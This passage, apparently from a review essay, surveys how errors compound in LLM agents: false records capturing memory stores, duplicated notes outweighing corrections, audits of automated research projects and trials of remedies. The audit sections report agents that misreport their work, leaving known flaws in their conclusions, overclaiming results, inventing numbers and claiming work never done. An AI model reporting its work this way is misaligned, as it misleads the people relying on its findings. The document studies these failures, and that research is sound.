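|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 75% |
| 24 | 15% | 85% |
| 48 | 9% | 91% |
| 96 | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| 192 | 3.2% | 96.8% |

When exactly half of the records in a store are false, the agent also writes falsehoods half of the time, so the store is balanced. But the balance is unstable. If 6 of 12 records are false and the next answer happens to be false too, the false share rises to 7 of 13 (54%). The agent then writes falsehoods 57% of the time, and the store starts to drift toward falsehood.

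The condition is simpler for a store that is almost clean. If a small share *f* of the store is false and the agent draws *k* records, the chance of drawing a false one is about *kf*. If the agent copies a lone false record with probability *c*, it writes a falsehood with probability of about *kfc*, which is more than *f* only if *c* is more than 1/*k*. In the experiment, *k* was eight, so the threshold was 12.5%. An agent that repeats a lone falsehood more often than that will tend to fill an almost clean store with copies of it.

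### Nearly clean or nearly all false

*Capture* is the state in which nearly all the records about a question are false. Chen and colleagues count a run as captured if more than half of its records are false at the end, but the share was much higher in most captured runs.

The main test ran five open models, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 44 invented facts, for a total of 220 runs. Each store started with nine false records out of ten. By the end, the stores in 39 runs were at most 31% false and those in 173 runs were at least 51% false, with only 8 in between. The lower group averaged 16% false and the upper group 95%.

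On average, the memory was 79% false at the end of a run, but only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten percentage points of that figure. The median, 98%, is much more representative, since 150 runs ended within ten points of it.

These extremes, with a gap between them, appear when a reader copies more falsehoods as it sees more of them. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a program that wrote falsehoods 30% of the time whatever it had read, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35% and 50% false, so having records that are either true or false doesn't produce the gap by itself. The gap remained when the store started with three different falsehoods, because the one the model copied most became more common and the others became rare.

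The table shows how the five models responded to mixed records and how often their stores ended in capture. The last column comes from a simulation in which a program wrote falsehoods at each model's measured copy rates.

| Model | False answers with 4 of 8 records false | False answers with 7 of 8 false | Runs captured | Capture in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 93% | 68.2% | 61.4% |
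| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 86% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 91% | 72.7% | 80.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 86% | 81.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The simulation's results are fairly close to those of the runs it is meant to reproduce, although its copy rates come from those same runs. When Chen and colleagues used the rates from half of the facts to predict capture on the other half, the error averaged 7 to 8 percentage points. Predictions based on only three facts were much less accurate and underestimated capture in four of the five models.

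### What decides which way a store goes

Two of Gemma's runs diverged early. In both, seven of the first eight records it drew were false. In one, Gemma answered with the true figure anyway and went on to give it 148 times out of 150, and the store ended 7% false. In the other, it never gave the true figure, and the store ended 99% false.

In a first batch of 15 runs, the direction in which the store had moved after about three answers predicted the outcome 12 times. Waiting until the thirtieth answer gave no better prediction. Chen and colleagues found that early luck did not fully explain this, although each answer counts for more while the store is small. By their calculation, a store could still have reached either extreme as late as step 49. Starting with 80 records instead of 10 should also have made the outcomes much more alike if early luck decided them, but they were almost as spread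 out as before.

Which fact was invented seems to matter more than luck or the choice of model. In the 220 runs, differences between the invented facts accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share, and differences between models for 6%. The copy function is therefore a less complete explanation than the simulation suggests. Gemma wrote a falsehood only 3% of the time when one of its eight records was false, far below the 12.5% threshold, so almost every store that started with a single false record should have avoided capture. Yet when Chen and colleagues ran Gemma on 20 such stores, 10 ended in capture.

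This is probably because the low copy rates come from a biased selection of runs. In the main test, 90% of the records in the stores were false at the start, so Gemma drew samples with just one false record only in runs where the share of false records was already falling. Those runs probably involved facts for which Gemma tended to produce the true figure. The company was invented, so Gemma could not have learned its figures beforehand, and the tendency presumably came from the numbers themselves or from how the software presented the records. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the copy function depends on more than the share of false records.

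The two-way split itself held up better. Gemma's stores ended in capture in 10 of 20 runs when they started 10% false, 14 of 20 when they started 30% false, and 15 of 20 when they started half false. None of these 60 runs finished in the gap between the two groups. The stores that started 10% false had an average final share of 46%, but no individual run ended near that value.

### Facts the model already knows

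An agent that already knows a fact has some protection against false notes about it. To measure this, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real capitals from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The planted falsehood was another real capital. They first asked each model each question ten times with an empty store to see how well it knew the answer.

When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of facts on which their prior knowledge was weakest, and 41% of the time for the third on which it was strongest. For the test's invented facts, on which they had no prior knowledge, the rate was 100%. Prior knowledge therefore helps, but a model may still contradict it when all the notes it retrieves are false.

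The threshold predicted the direction of drift in 353 of 360 runs with real facts, all from stores that started 10% false. The copy rates used for these predictions came from the same runs, so the result shows that copy rates and the direction of drift are related, but not that the threshold can forecast drift in advance. Only about 5% of these runs ended in capture, so a rule that always predicted a fall could have been right in as many as 341 of them. By contrast, about half of Gemma's runs on invented facts ended in capture from the same starting point.

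Greater general ability gave no such protection on invented facts. With two stronger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, 85% of runs ended in capture (all 20 with Claude and 14 of 20 with GPT-4o), though Chen and colleagues had expected fewer than half. These stores started 90% false, and both models are now well behind the best available, so the result is little evidence of how current models would handle an occasional wrong note.

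### Random draws and ranked searches

Memory systems commonly rank records by their similarity to the question. Switching from random draws to a similarity search reduced capture from 53% to 3% for stores that started 10% false, but raised it from 93% to 100% for stores that started 90% false.

The search could not separate true records from false ones, because it matched records to the question, and a question about a company's figure doesn't contain the figure. In a preliminary check, it returned the same eight records at every step. Random draws occasionally let a minority of records dominate a sample and start a trend, whereas a fixed selection keeps the agent on the side where it began. When Chen and colleagues fixed four of the eight places and drew the other four at random, capture from stores that started 10% false was 15%, compared with 45% when all eight were random.

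The published capture rates therefore apply to random retrieval and can't be carried over to an ordinary memory system. They also come from stores that the researchers seeded with falsehoods, so they don't show how often an agent would start the process with a mistake of its own. And in each run the researchers repeated one short question, while a real agent's questions vary and its answers contain more than a single figure.

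### Errors that come back

The limit on false records depends on a memory that keeps everything. Many agents instead rewrite a running summary, and each rewrite can drop a false claim or bring it back. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces both in one episode of an agent in a simulated world. The agent's summary placed it in the bathroom and said a metal pot held an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot.

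The false claim about the pot survived several more rewrites, became vague and then disappeared without any correction. The agent corrected the location but later got it wrong again. Choi and colleagues chose this episode after seeing it, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

An error may also return through the record of the agent's actions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. An agent saves a false rule, acts on it and stores the trajectory. Later it looks for lessons in its past trajectories, sees the same action and derives the same rule.

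Suppose the agent researching the footbridge has saved the rule "the year in the file name is the year of the event". The rule is wrong, because the council names its files by the year it archived them. The agent uses the rule in ten tasks, and the record of each shows it taking a date from a file name and finishing the job. If someone then deletes the rule, the ten records remain, and an agent that looks through them for useful habits may well write the rule down again.

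This cycle is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Wang and colleagues examined rules that agents had stored in six combinations of model and task. They flagged a rule if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, a rule derived from earlier trajectories was more likely to be flagged if a flagged rule had been in the agent's context during one of those trajectories. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

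A flagged rule isn't necessarily false. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on difficult tasks, and trajectories from those tasks may produce more rules for difficult tasks. Old and new rules would then both be flagged even if neither contained an error. The audit also didn't establish that a new rule repeated the mistake in the old one, and it doesn't report how many rules were in each group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't establish cause.

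They also tested the effect of wrong rules in a controlled experiment. On 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 20% of the time with wrong rules and 23% with none, a difference of about one task. The agent did not then write new rules, so the experiment covered only the first step of the cycle. Zhu and colleagues' study of self-confirmation traps gives better evidence for each half of the cycle, but neither team followed an error through a full cycle.

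### One source, many copies

A claim can also gain influence when an agent saves several versions of it. Ten notes derived from one web page are one piece of evidence, but a search may return them as if they were ten separate pieces. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) use *memory echo* for the extra places a claim gains in search results through repeated processing, without any new independent evidence.

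They tested this with 190 questions and four memory systems. Each store received an outdated claim, actually the answer to a different question, along with some neutral records. In one version, the system only stored the claim. In another, it also retrieved the claim six times, and in a third, it saved a new version after each of the six retrievals. All the stores then received the same verified correction. After 30 more searches that saved nothing, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the question.

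Li and colleagues measure how much of the search results the old claim occupies with *echo density*:

ED = Σ *w*ᵣ*b*ᵣ*s*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ.

Here *b*ᵣ is 1 if the record at rank *r* comes from the old claim and 0 otherwise, and *s*ᵣ is its similarity in meaning to that claim. The weight *w*ᵣ = 1/log₂(*r* + 1) makes higher-ranked records count more. With five results, one exact copy in first place gives a density of 0.34, while exact copies in the first three places give 0.72.

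When the system read the claim six times, the density was about 0.39 to 0.40, the same as when it left the claim alone. Saving a new version each time raised the density to 0.93. Rereading an old note therefore causes an echo only if the agent also saves what it has read as something new.

| Measure | Stored once or only reread | Saved again six times |
|---|---|---|
| Echo density before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
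| Echo density just after the correction | not given | 0.70–0.72 |
| Echo density at the last of 30 later searches | not given | 0.65–0.67 |
| Final answers that were correct | 98% | 64–68% |
| Final answers that gave the old claim | 0% | 20–23% |

The correction lowered the density, which then stayed almost level through the 30 searches. Nothing in the store had changed, so the copies kept taking the same places in the results. The correction was one record against seven, and in at least a fifth of cases it was not returned. Answers that repeated the old claim account for about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. The rest came from other wrong answers, perhaps because the copies had displaced useful records or the model could not reconcile the conflicting ones.

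Because of the comparison with rereading, this is good evidence that saving the copies caused the harm, but weaker evidence of how large the harm is in practice. The researchers planted the old claim and had the system save a version after every retrieval, which a real agent may not do. The four memory systems are also less independent than they appear, because three gave identical densities at all 30 searches.

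Memory echo explains how copies of a wrong note can outweigh a correction even when a search ranks its results. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, ranking protected memory stores whose records were mostly true at the start, but the search kept returning the same records. If new copies can enter the top results, as they did with memory echo, copies of one wrong note may eventually fill them.

### A research agent over many sessions

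None of these experiments followed a research agent through a long project, so any prediction about one is an inference from them. The feedback loop is closed only when the agent answers from its own notes. An agent that returns to original sources keeps adding outside evidence, which Chen and colleagues' models could not do. The predictions therefore apply mainly to matters that the agent treats as settled and no longer looks up.

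On those matters, errors should be concentrated in a few questions instead of spread over all of them. Suppose an agent has 20 notes on each of 100 questions, and five of the questions have reached capture. About 95% of its notes are then correct. A person who checks ten notes at random has a 60% chance of finding no errors, yet the agent will answer those five questions falsely nearly every time, and its notes will support the false answers.

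The risk should be highest on questions about which the model has little knowledge. Research agents get many of these, since people seldom commission research into questions a model can already answer. The first few notes on a question should also matter more than later ones, especially if the search keeps returning the same records. An agent that summarises its notes after every session and saves the summary with them should be more vulnerable than one that only rereads its notes.

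In the footbridge project, the agent might save "closed in 2018" in its first session and repeat it in a timeline, a draft and two session summaries. By the sixth session, a search for the closure date could return five records with the date 2018, all from one misreading. The inspection report with the correct date may still be in the store, but ranked sixth, and the agent has little reason to read that far.

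## What audits of research agents show

Most of the experiments so far begin with an error and follow its effects. Auditors instead let an agent finish a research project, then read the record and list what went wrong. Several audits from 2026 found serious failures in most of the projects they examined. It is much harder to tell how many of those failures were snowballing, because an audit normally has only one version of each project and can't show what the agent would have done without its earlier mistake.

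### The closest thing to a count

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight agents on 100 tasks based on published papers. For each task, the agent received a description of what the field had believed and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's conclusion. It then planned a study, searched the literature, ran code, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it. The resulting collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 trajectories averaging 92 steps. Human experts read some of them and listed 45 failure patterns. Claude Opus 5, a judge with access to each agent's code, logs and data, then labelled all 800.

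The pattern closest to snowballing is "cascading error propagation", in which small early errors compound into complete failure. The judge marked it as established in 190 trajectories (23.8%) and flagged it with reservations in another 134. The rate ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 36% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

However, the paper's own example of this pattern is hardly snowballing. An agent was measuring the accuracy of weather forecasts, and its formula divided by the number of latitudes in the data (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This inflated every result by a factor of the square root of 240/121, or about 1.41, so the agent reported a forecast error of 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. The later calculations were correct but started from a faulty number, so Mukherjee and colleagues would call the resulting errors accumulation errors. The failure also wasn't complete,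 because comparisons between forecasting methods still came out right.

A better example of snowballing comes from an agent that made a tenfold unit error while simulating battery wear. Its results implied that one type of wear was practically undetectable from voltage measurements, although the paper it was following had detected it. The agent attributed this to a property of the graphite electrode rather than a mistake in its code, and reported it as a critical finding. This is elaboration, because the false explanation supports the earlier error. Fei and colleagues instead classify it as a lack of scepticism toward intermediate results, a pattern in 39.4% of trajectories. The 23.8% figure therefore misses some cases of snowballing, as well as including other problems.

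The judging procedure probably raised the counts as well. The judge was told to list 25 to 40 distinct problems per trajectory, or fewer for very limited runs, and a program rejected analyses that listed too few. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more. On 50 trajectories, its labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each pattern. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough ranking of the patterns.

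### Flaws that agents found and left in place

In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of trajectories, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple model for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems with a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the network explained less than 8% of the variation in demand, and the agent noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent called the network "almost certainly broken" and its own headline finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% advantage.

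This looks like the result in *Contextual Drag*, where a wrong draft continued to influence some models after they had correctly rejected it. It may have a simpler cause, because the agents reviewed reports they had already written, and a flawed conclusion stayed in place unless the agent changed it. The agents also had fixed limits on time and tokens, and Fei and colleagues don't report how much of either was left when the reviews took place. They attribute the pattern to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", the ability to check one's work and act on the result, but this describes the behaviour more than it explains it.

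The finding shows that the agents left their conclusions uncorrected, but further evidence is needed to show that those conclusions led to new errors. The finding also suggests that better error detection would not be enough, since these agents had already detected the problem.

### Reports that do not match the work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these studies. The agents had detailed instructions, no time limit and up to five further sessions to review and finish their work. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 papers against criteria the scientists had helped write. None met all the criteria, and 114 failed the integrity part, which tested, for example, whether the paper described the work truthfully.

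The agents differed greatly. The run times and percentages in this table come from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the same papers.

| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 1.3 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5.3 hours |
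| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 4.8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 19.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 7.5 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 5.6 hours |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 13.9 hours |

A paper failed if it missed a single integrity criterion, so the pass counts make the agents look further apart than the percentages do. The pass counts also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Claude still rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so bias in GPT-6 Astra doesn't seem to explain their lead.

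The text did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and 68 papers claimed work that the agent had never done. Many of the discrepancies were small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 211 reported results by hand to see whether the wrong numbers were invented. They found no proper support for 53, but 47 of these did appear in the agent's files, where they described something else. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an average, and another reported the result of a single run as the average of three. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way.

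That estimate is probably too high, because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong one often matches something by chance. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files. An invented number would therefore usually look misattributed. In one paper, a multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The mix-ups between closely related results are more convincing evidence of misattribution, and they show that at least some of the errors were not invented.

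A wrong number of either kind counts as snowballing only if an earlier error led to it. An agent that copies a number from the wrong row of a table has made a new mistake, even at the end of a long project.

Errors clustered within papers. GPT-5.6 Sol met 88.7% of the integrity criteria, with about 18 criteria per paper. If its failures had been independent, about 12% of its papers would have met every criterion, but 40% did. As with false claims in long answers, this clustering has several possible causes. Some studies were harder than others, and a single false statement can violate more than one criterion.

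Run time is another indirect test, because snowballing might make longer projects less reliable. Papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. But the slower agents were mostly the weaker ones, and the relationship disappeared when Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the task. Lee and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship among runs by the same agent. This is only weak evidence against strong snowballing, because the agents decided when to stop and some may have used the extra hours to find and correct mistakes.

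### A check that inherited the mistake

One project in *Into the Unknown* shows how an early error can survive repeated checking. Claude Fable 5 had planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to start the experiments included them only at setting 7. The agent then wrote a second program to check that all the experiments had finished, and took the list of experiments from the first program instead of the plan. The second program reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete, although the four planned at setting 6 had never started. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews, and the four experiments remained missing.

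The agent made two mistakes here. Using the wrong list for the checker was poor design, but it did harm only because that list was already incomplete. Each later review drew a reasonable conclusion from a false report. Like the invented bridge repairs, the checker made the original error look independently confirmed.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from The AI Scientist, an earlier research agent. The agent planned to test several versions of a procedure. A later revision of the code tested only one, but the finished paper still described all of them.

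Such cases may be common, but nobody has counted them. Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories and found "lenient self-verification" in 58. This category covers any agent that accepted a limited check as proof or overlooked contrary evidence, and they don't say how often the check itself contained an earlier error. In 34 of the 64, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, but noted the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. This overlaps with the most common pattern in AutoResearchEval. The rate of 53% is lower than in AutoResearchEval, but here people read the trajectories and had no quota of problems to find.

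### Tracing wrong answers to earlier errors

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked directly for links between errors. They tested five commercial deep-research agents and an open-source one, all of which search the web and write a report. They used 100 questions that tended to produce hallucinations, a quarter of which had no valid answer. They split each agent's visible record into planned actions and individual claims, and checked these with software.

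In the five agents whose planning was visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in the material the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source. The first range suggests that errors rarely determined what the agents did next, but it leaves out cases in which one false claim led to another without changing the plan.

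A second analysis covered those cases by linking two errors if the later one followed logically from the earlier one or built on it. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains occurred in the first third of the run. Zhan and colleagues suggest that early errors make later steps more vulnerable, but chance alone would produce nearly the same figure. If errors were spread evenly over a run and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier of the two would fall in the first third with probability

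1 − (2/3)² = 56%.

The links also include simple repetition, since a restated claim follows logically from the original. They therefore combine persistence with new errors.

For the 50 questions with short answers, Zhan and colleagues looked for the earliest error that led to the agent's failure. In most agents, this was often an unsupported claim in an intermediate summary. Finding this error is useful for repairing an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent would have succeeded without it. Many runs would probably have failed anyway, since none of the six agents correctly answered more than 28% of the questions that had an answer, even with two attempts.

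### How errors become harder to see

When researchers plant errors themselves, they know where each one started. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false statements at the start of a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. The agents used the false figures in further calculations, then in a written account, and finally in an edited conclusion. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last, and 23.7% reached the final output completely undetected.

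The footbridge history would pass through similar stages. A reader can check "closed in 2018" against the inspection report. To check "shut for three years", the reader must first work out which dates the agent used. Once the wording becomes "a fairly brief closure", the reader has nothing definite to look up.

Singh and Pawar treat the process as a series of independent steps at which an error can escape detection, with probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Their product is 10.6%, less than half of the 23.7% that went undetected. If the two figures describe the same outcome, an error that escapes one check must be more likely than average to escape the next, probably because some errors are hard to spot in any form.

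The timing of checks made a large difference to how many planted errors survived. When the researchers checked the material at each handoff between agents, 16.2% survived. When they used the same tools only at the end, 58.4% did, just 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. About 61% must have survived with no check, so almost four in ten disappeared without one.

The experiment shows that errors can persist while becoming harder to recognise, but not that they caused the agents to make more mistakes. Correctly calculating a ratio from a false figure isn't a new mistake, because the reasoning is sound and only the premise is wrong.

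### How much of the failure is snowballing

The table sorts the main findings by whether they involve an earlier error.

| Finding | Frequency | Relation to snowballing |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming or hiding negative results (Fei and colleagues) | 78.1% of trajectories | Needs no earlier error |
| Invented results (Fei and colleagues) | 15.6% of trajectories | Needs no earlier error |
| Severe flaw found but not corrected (Fei and colleagues) | 82.5% of trajectories | Persistence |
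| Early errors that compound (Fei and colleagues) | 23.8% of trajectories | Mixture of snowballing and sound inference |
| Actions based on an earlier hallucination (Zhan and colleagues) | 0.2–1.8% of planned actions | Probably snowballing, but without a corrected comparison |
| Planted errors that survive a final check (Singh and Pawar) | 58.4% of planted errors | Persistence |

An agent may exaggerate a result because its training favoured impressive reports, and it would then do so even if all its earlier work were correct. The rate of invented results also varied widely between models, from 3% for two Claude models to 36% for Qwen3.7-Max. This suggests differences in the models' general reliability more than effects of events during a particular project.

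Some of these failures could still be snowballing. Suppose an agent fails to run a planned check, later finds the check in its outline and writes that the results passed it. An auditor would record a false claim of completed work, but the earlier omission would have led to that claim. The audits don't separate such cases from fabrications that didn't stem from an earlier error.

Snowballing probably accounts for a minority of the failures in these audits, because the most common types can occur without it. There is no good basis for a more precise estimate.

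### What a trajectory study would have to record

To measure snowballing in real projects, researchers would have to restart the agent from the point just after an error, leaving the error in for some runs and correcting it in others. Besides a list of the agent's actions, they would need a copy of the files at that point and the exact context before each model call, including any summaries and retrieved notes, because an error removed from the conversation could return from a note or a data file. They would also need to know the evidence for each claim. Rasheed and colleagues point out that ordinary logs show which sources an agent opened but not which passage supports which statement, or where two sources conflict. With that information, researchers could distinguish new errors from statements that repeat the original error or follow correctly from it.

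A single corrected run would prove little, because the agent might behave differently the second time by chance. If the first error raises the probability of a particular later one from 20% to 30%, detecting the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 290 continuations with the error and 290 without it. The papers in *Into the Unknown* took an average of 14 hours each. Testing one error with nearly 600 continuations from the halfway point would therefore take about 4,000 hours, twice as long as the entire benchmark. It would be more practical to correct many different errors a few times each and combine the results, much as Zhu and colleagues did with agents' stored lessons.

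Most published research agents don't come with enough information for outsiders to audit their runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. The trajectories published by Fei and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues would be a good place to start.

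### Research that corrected its own errors

Research agents also catch mistakes, including some that could have ruined a project. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent timed its training program at 14.67 seconds per step. It recognised that most of this was start-up time, measured again and got 0.10 seconds. It then tested the program on real data and settled on a more cautious estimate of 0.22 seconds. The agent still delivered nothing, because it ended its session assuming that the software would wake it when training finished.

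Separate agents can catch errors that the original agent has no reason to question. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which one agent chooses an open problem and writes a program to score solutions, and a second agent, starting afresh, looks for faults in both. In one of three fully autonomous runs, the second agent found that the record to be beaten was out of date, and the system corrected the task before searching for solutions. But in another run, the scoring program pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the checks caught it.

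The strongest contrary evidence comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Three withdrawals in one day don't give an error rate for the whole collection, but about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A model can evidently produce long arguments that aren't full of errors, and a proof checker will reject a false step even if it fits the rest of the argument.

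It is unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts shared one error. An error could have spread between them if one relied on a faulty result from another. If the model instead made the same mistake independently in all three, the cause would be a weakness in the model, and correcting one manuscript would not have fixed the others.

### What this means for alignment research

Ding and colleagues find that automated discovery is most trustworthy where something other than the model's own opinion decides whether a result is correct. There is no such check yet for many questions in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to tell whether they do. Computers can check whether a program runs or a statistic matches the data, but many of the field's central claims depend on judgement, for example about whether a test measures deception or whether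 a model has merely learned to recognise the test.

The AI Scientist made an error of judgement even though every number it reported was real. Its task was to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. According to Rasheed and colleagues, accuracy rose in the experiments, but so did the use of computing resources. The paper still claimed improved efficiency and cited the accuracy figures as evidence. The system's reviewer missed the error; it checked the paper for internal consistency but did not compare it with the original goal.

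In an alignment project, an agent might test whether a new training method makes a model more honest. Suppose the agent wrongly counts every refusal to answer as an honest reply. The method makes the model refuse more often, so the honesty score rises. To explain why the score rises most on dangerous questions, the agent proposes that the method has given the model a stronger sense of responsibility. In the next session, it designs new experiments to study this supposed effect. The program runs without errors, and even a notebook that traced every number to its source would not show the mistake.

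A reviewer could find this mistake quickly by reading some of the model's original replies, but will probably miss it if given only the agent's scores and summary. Reviewing agents often have the same problem because they tend to work from the same evidence as the agent they are reviewing. They check whether that evidence is consistent but don't question how the agent produced it. If the pattern in Singh and Pawar's experiment also holds here, the best time to check is right after the agent labels the replies, before it turns the labels into scores and the scores into an explanation.

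An agent's good results in mathematics are therefore a poor guide to its reliability in alignment research. The audits of open-ended projects are more relevant, although *Into the Unknown* drew its problems mainly from physics, chemistry, materials science and scientific computing. Its agents also had criteria written with the help of experts who knew what a sound result would look like. An agent working on a new alignment question may have to choose the criteria itself, and if it chooses badly, all its later checks may use the same faulty criteria.

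## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to limit snowballing by cleaning up the context, retraining the model and changing what an agent stores. Most of these remedies recover only part of the lost accuracy. Several also discard correct work, and few of the studies measure how much.

### Showing the model less of its past

The most direct remedy is to remove old errors from the context. Sinha and colleagues tried this on the running-sum task with Gemma3 12B, using software that kept only the most recent turns. The fewer turns it kept, the longer the model could continue the sum accurately.

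Dropping old turns suits the running sum unusually well, because the model needs only the last total and the new word. An agent writing a history of the footbridge would lose the inspection report along with its misreading of the report. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing errors, because dropping old turns shortens the context, and accuracy on this task falls with length even when the history is free of errors.

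Self-checks worked less well. The researchers told the models to verify the previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved. Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing did better at first, but the checks used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply.

The researchers also had Gemma3 12B answer each turn several times and took the majority answer. This helped only marginally, much less than written reasoning did for about the same number of tokens. One likely reason is that every sample was generated from the same history, so an error there could skew them all in the same way. Voting worked much better in *Contextual Drag*, where each attempt started without a draft.

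### Cleaning up a failed draft

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning a wrong draft before the model uses it. In one, the model rewrites the draft to improve it. In the other, it first writes a general strategy for the problem without the draft, then keeps only the steps from the draft that seem correct and useful for that strategy. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for six open models when they were not instructed to check the draft.

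| Task | No draft | Wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 59.2 | 48.6 | 59.3 | 57.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 54.8 | 28.9 | 36.0 | 54.4 |
| Code reasoning | 69.1 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 60.9 |

Filtering recovered 85% of the loss in mathematics, 98% in science and about half in code. Rewriting recovered all of the loss in mathematics but only 27% in science. Cheng and colleagues think filtering was more dependable because the model wrote its strategy before the draft could influence it, whereas a model rewriting a draft is still exposed to the draft's mistakes.

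The averages hide large differences between models. In mathematics, filtering the draft raised Nemotron-32B's score to 92%, above its 80% with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 46% with the filtered draft, up from 42% with the unfiltered one but below its 59% with no draft.

Both methods at least double the computation needed to answer. Since all the drafts in this comparison were wrong, deleting them would have restored the no-draft score with no extra computation. Cleaning a draft is meant to save whatever is good in it, so a fairer test would mix right and wrong drafts and compare cleaning with deletion.

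### Training on planted mistakes

Training a model on its own mistakes goes back at least to Ranzato and colleagues in 2015. In 2024, Kumar and others proposed a method that has the model answer a question twice and rewards it for improving on its first answer. According to Nam and colleagues, the method also keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. Without that constraint, the model could earn a bigger reward by doing badly on the first attempt.

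Nam and colleagues put wrong answers into the context during training and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. They trained three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on either school science questions or questions about what people think and feel. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the same reinforcement learning but without the wrong answers in the context.

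The models trained with planted mistakes were later 43% more accurate than the comparison models when faced with wrong answers in their own earlier turns, and 60% more accurate when the wrong answer came from the user. The scores in the paper match the second figure but give about 38% for the first. These gains start from a low base, so a better measure is how close the models came to their original accuracy. The table shows this for two tests not used in training, with three wrong answers in the context.

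| Test and model | Untrained, no errors | Untrained, with errors | Ordinary training, with errors | Planted-error training, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters' motives: Qwen2.5-3B | 59.3 | 32.1 | 34.6 | 56.7 |
| Characters' motives: Gemma-2-2B | 38.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Characters' motives: Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 62.1 |
| Broad knowledge: Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
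| Broad knowledge: Gemma-2-2B | 28.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
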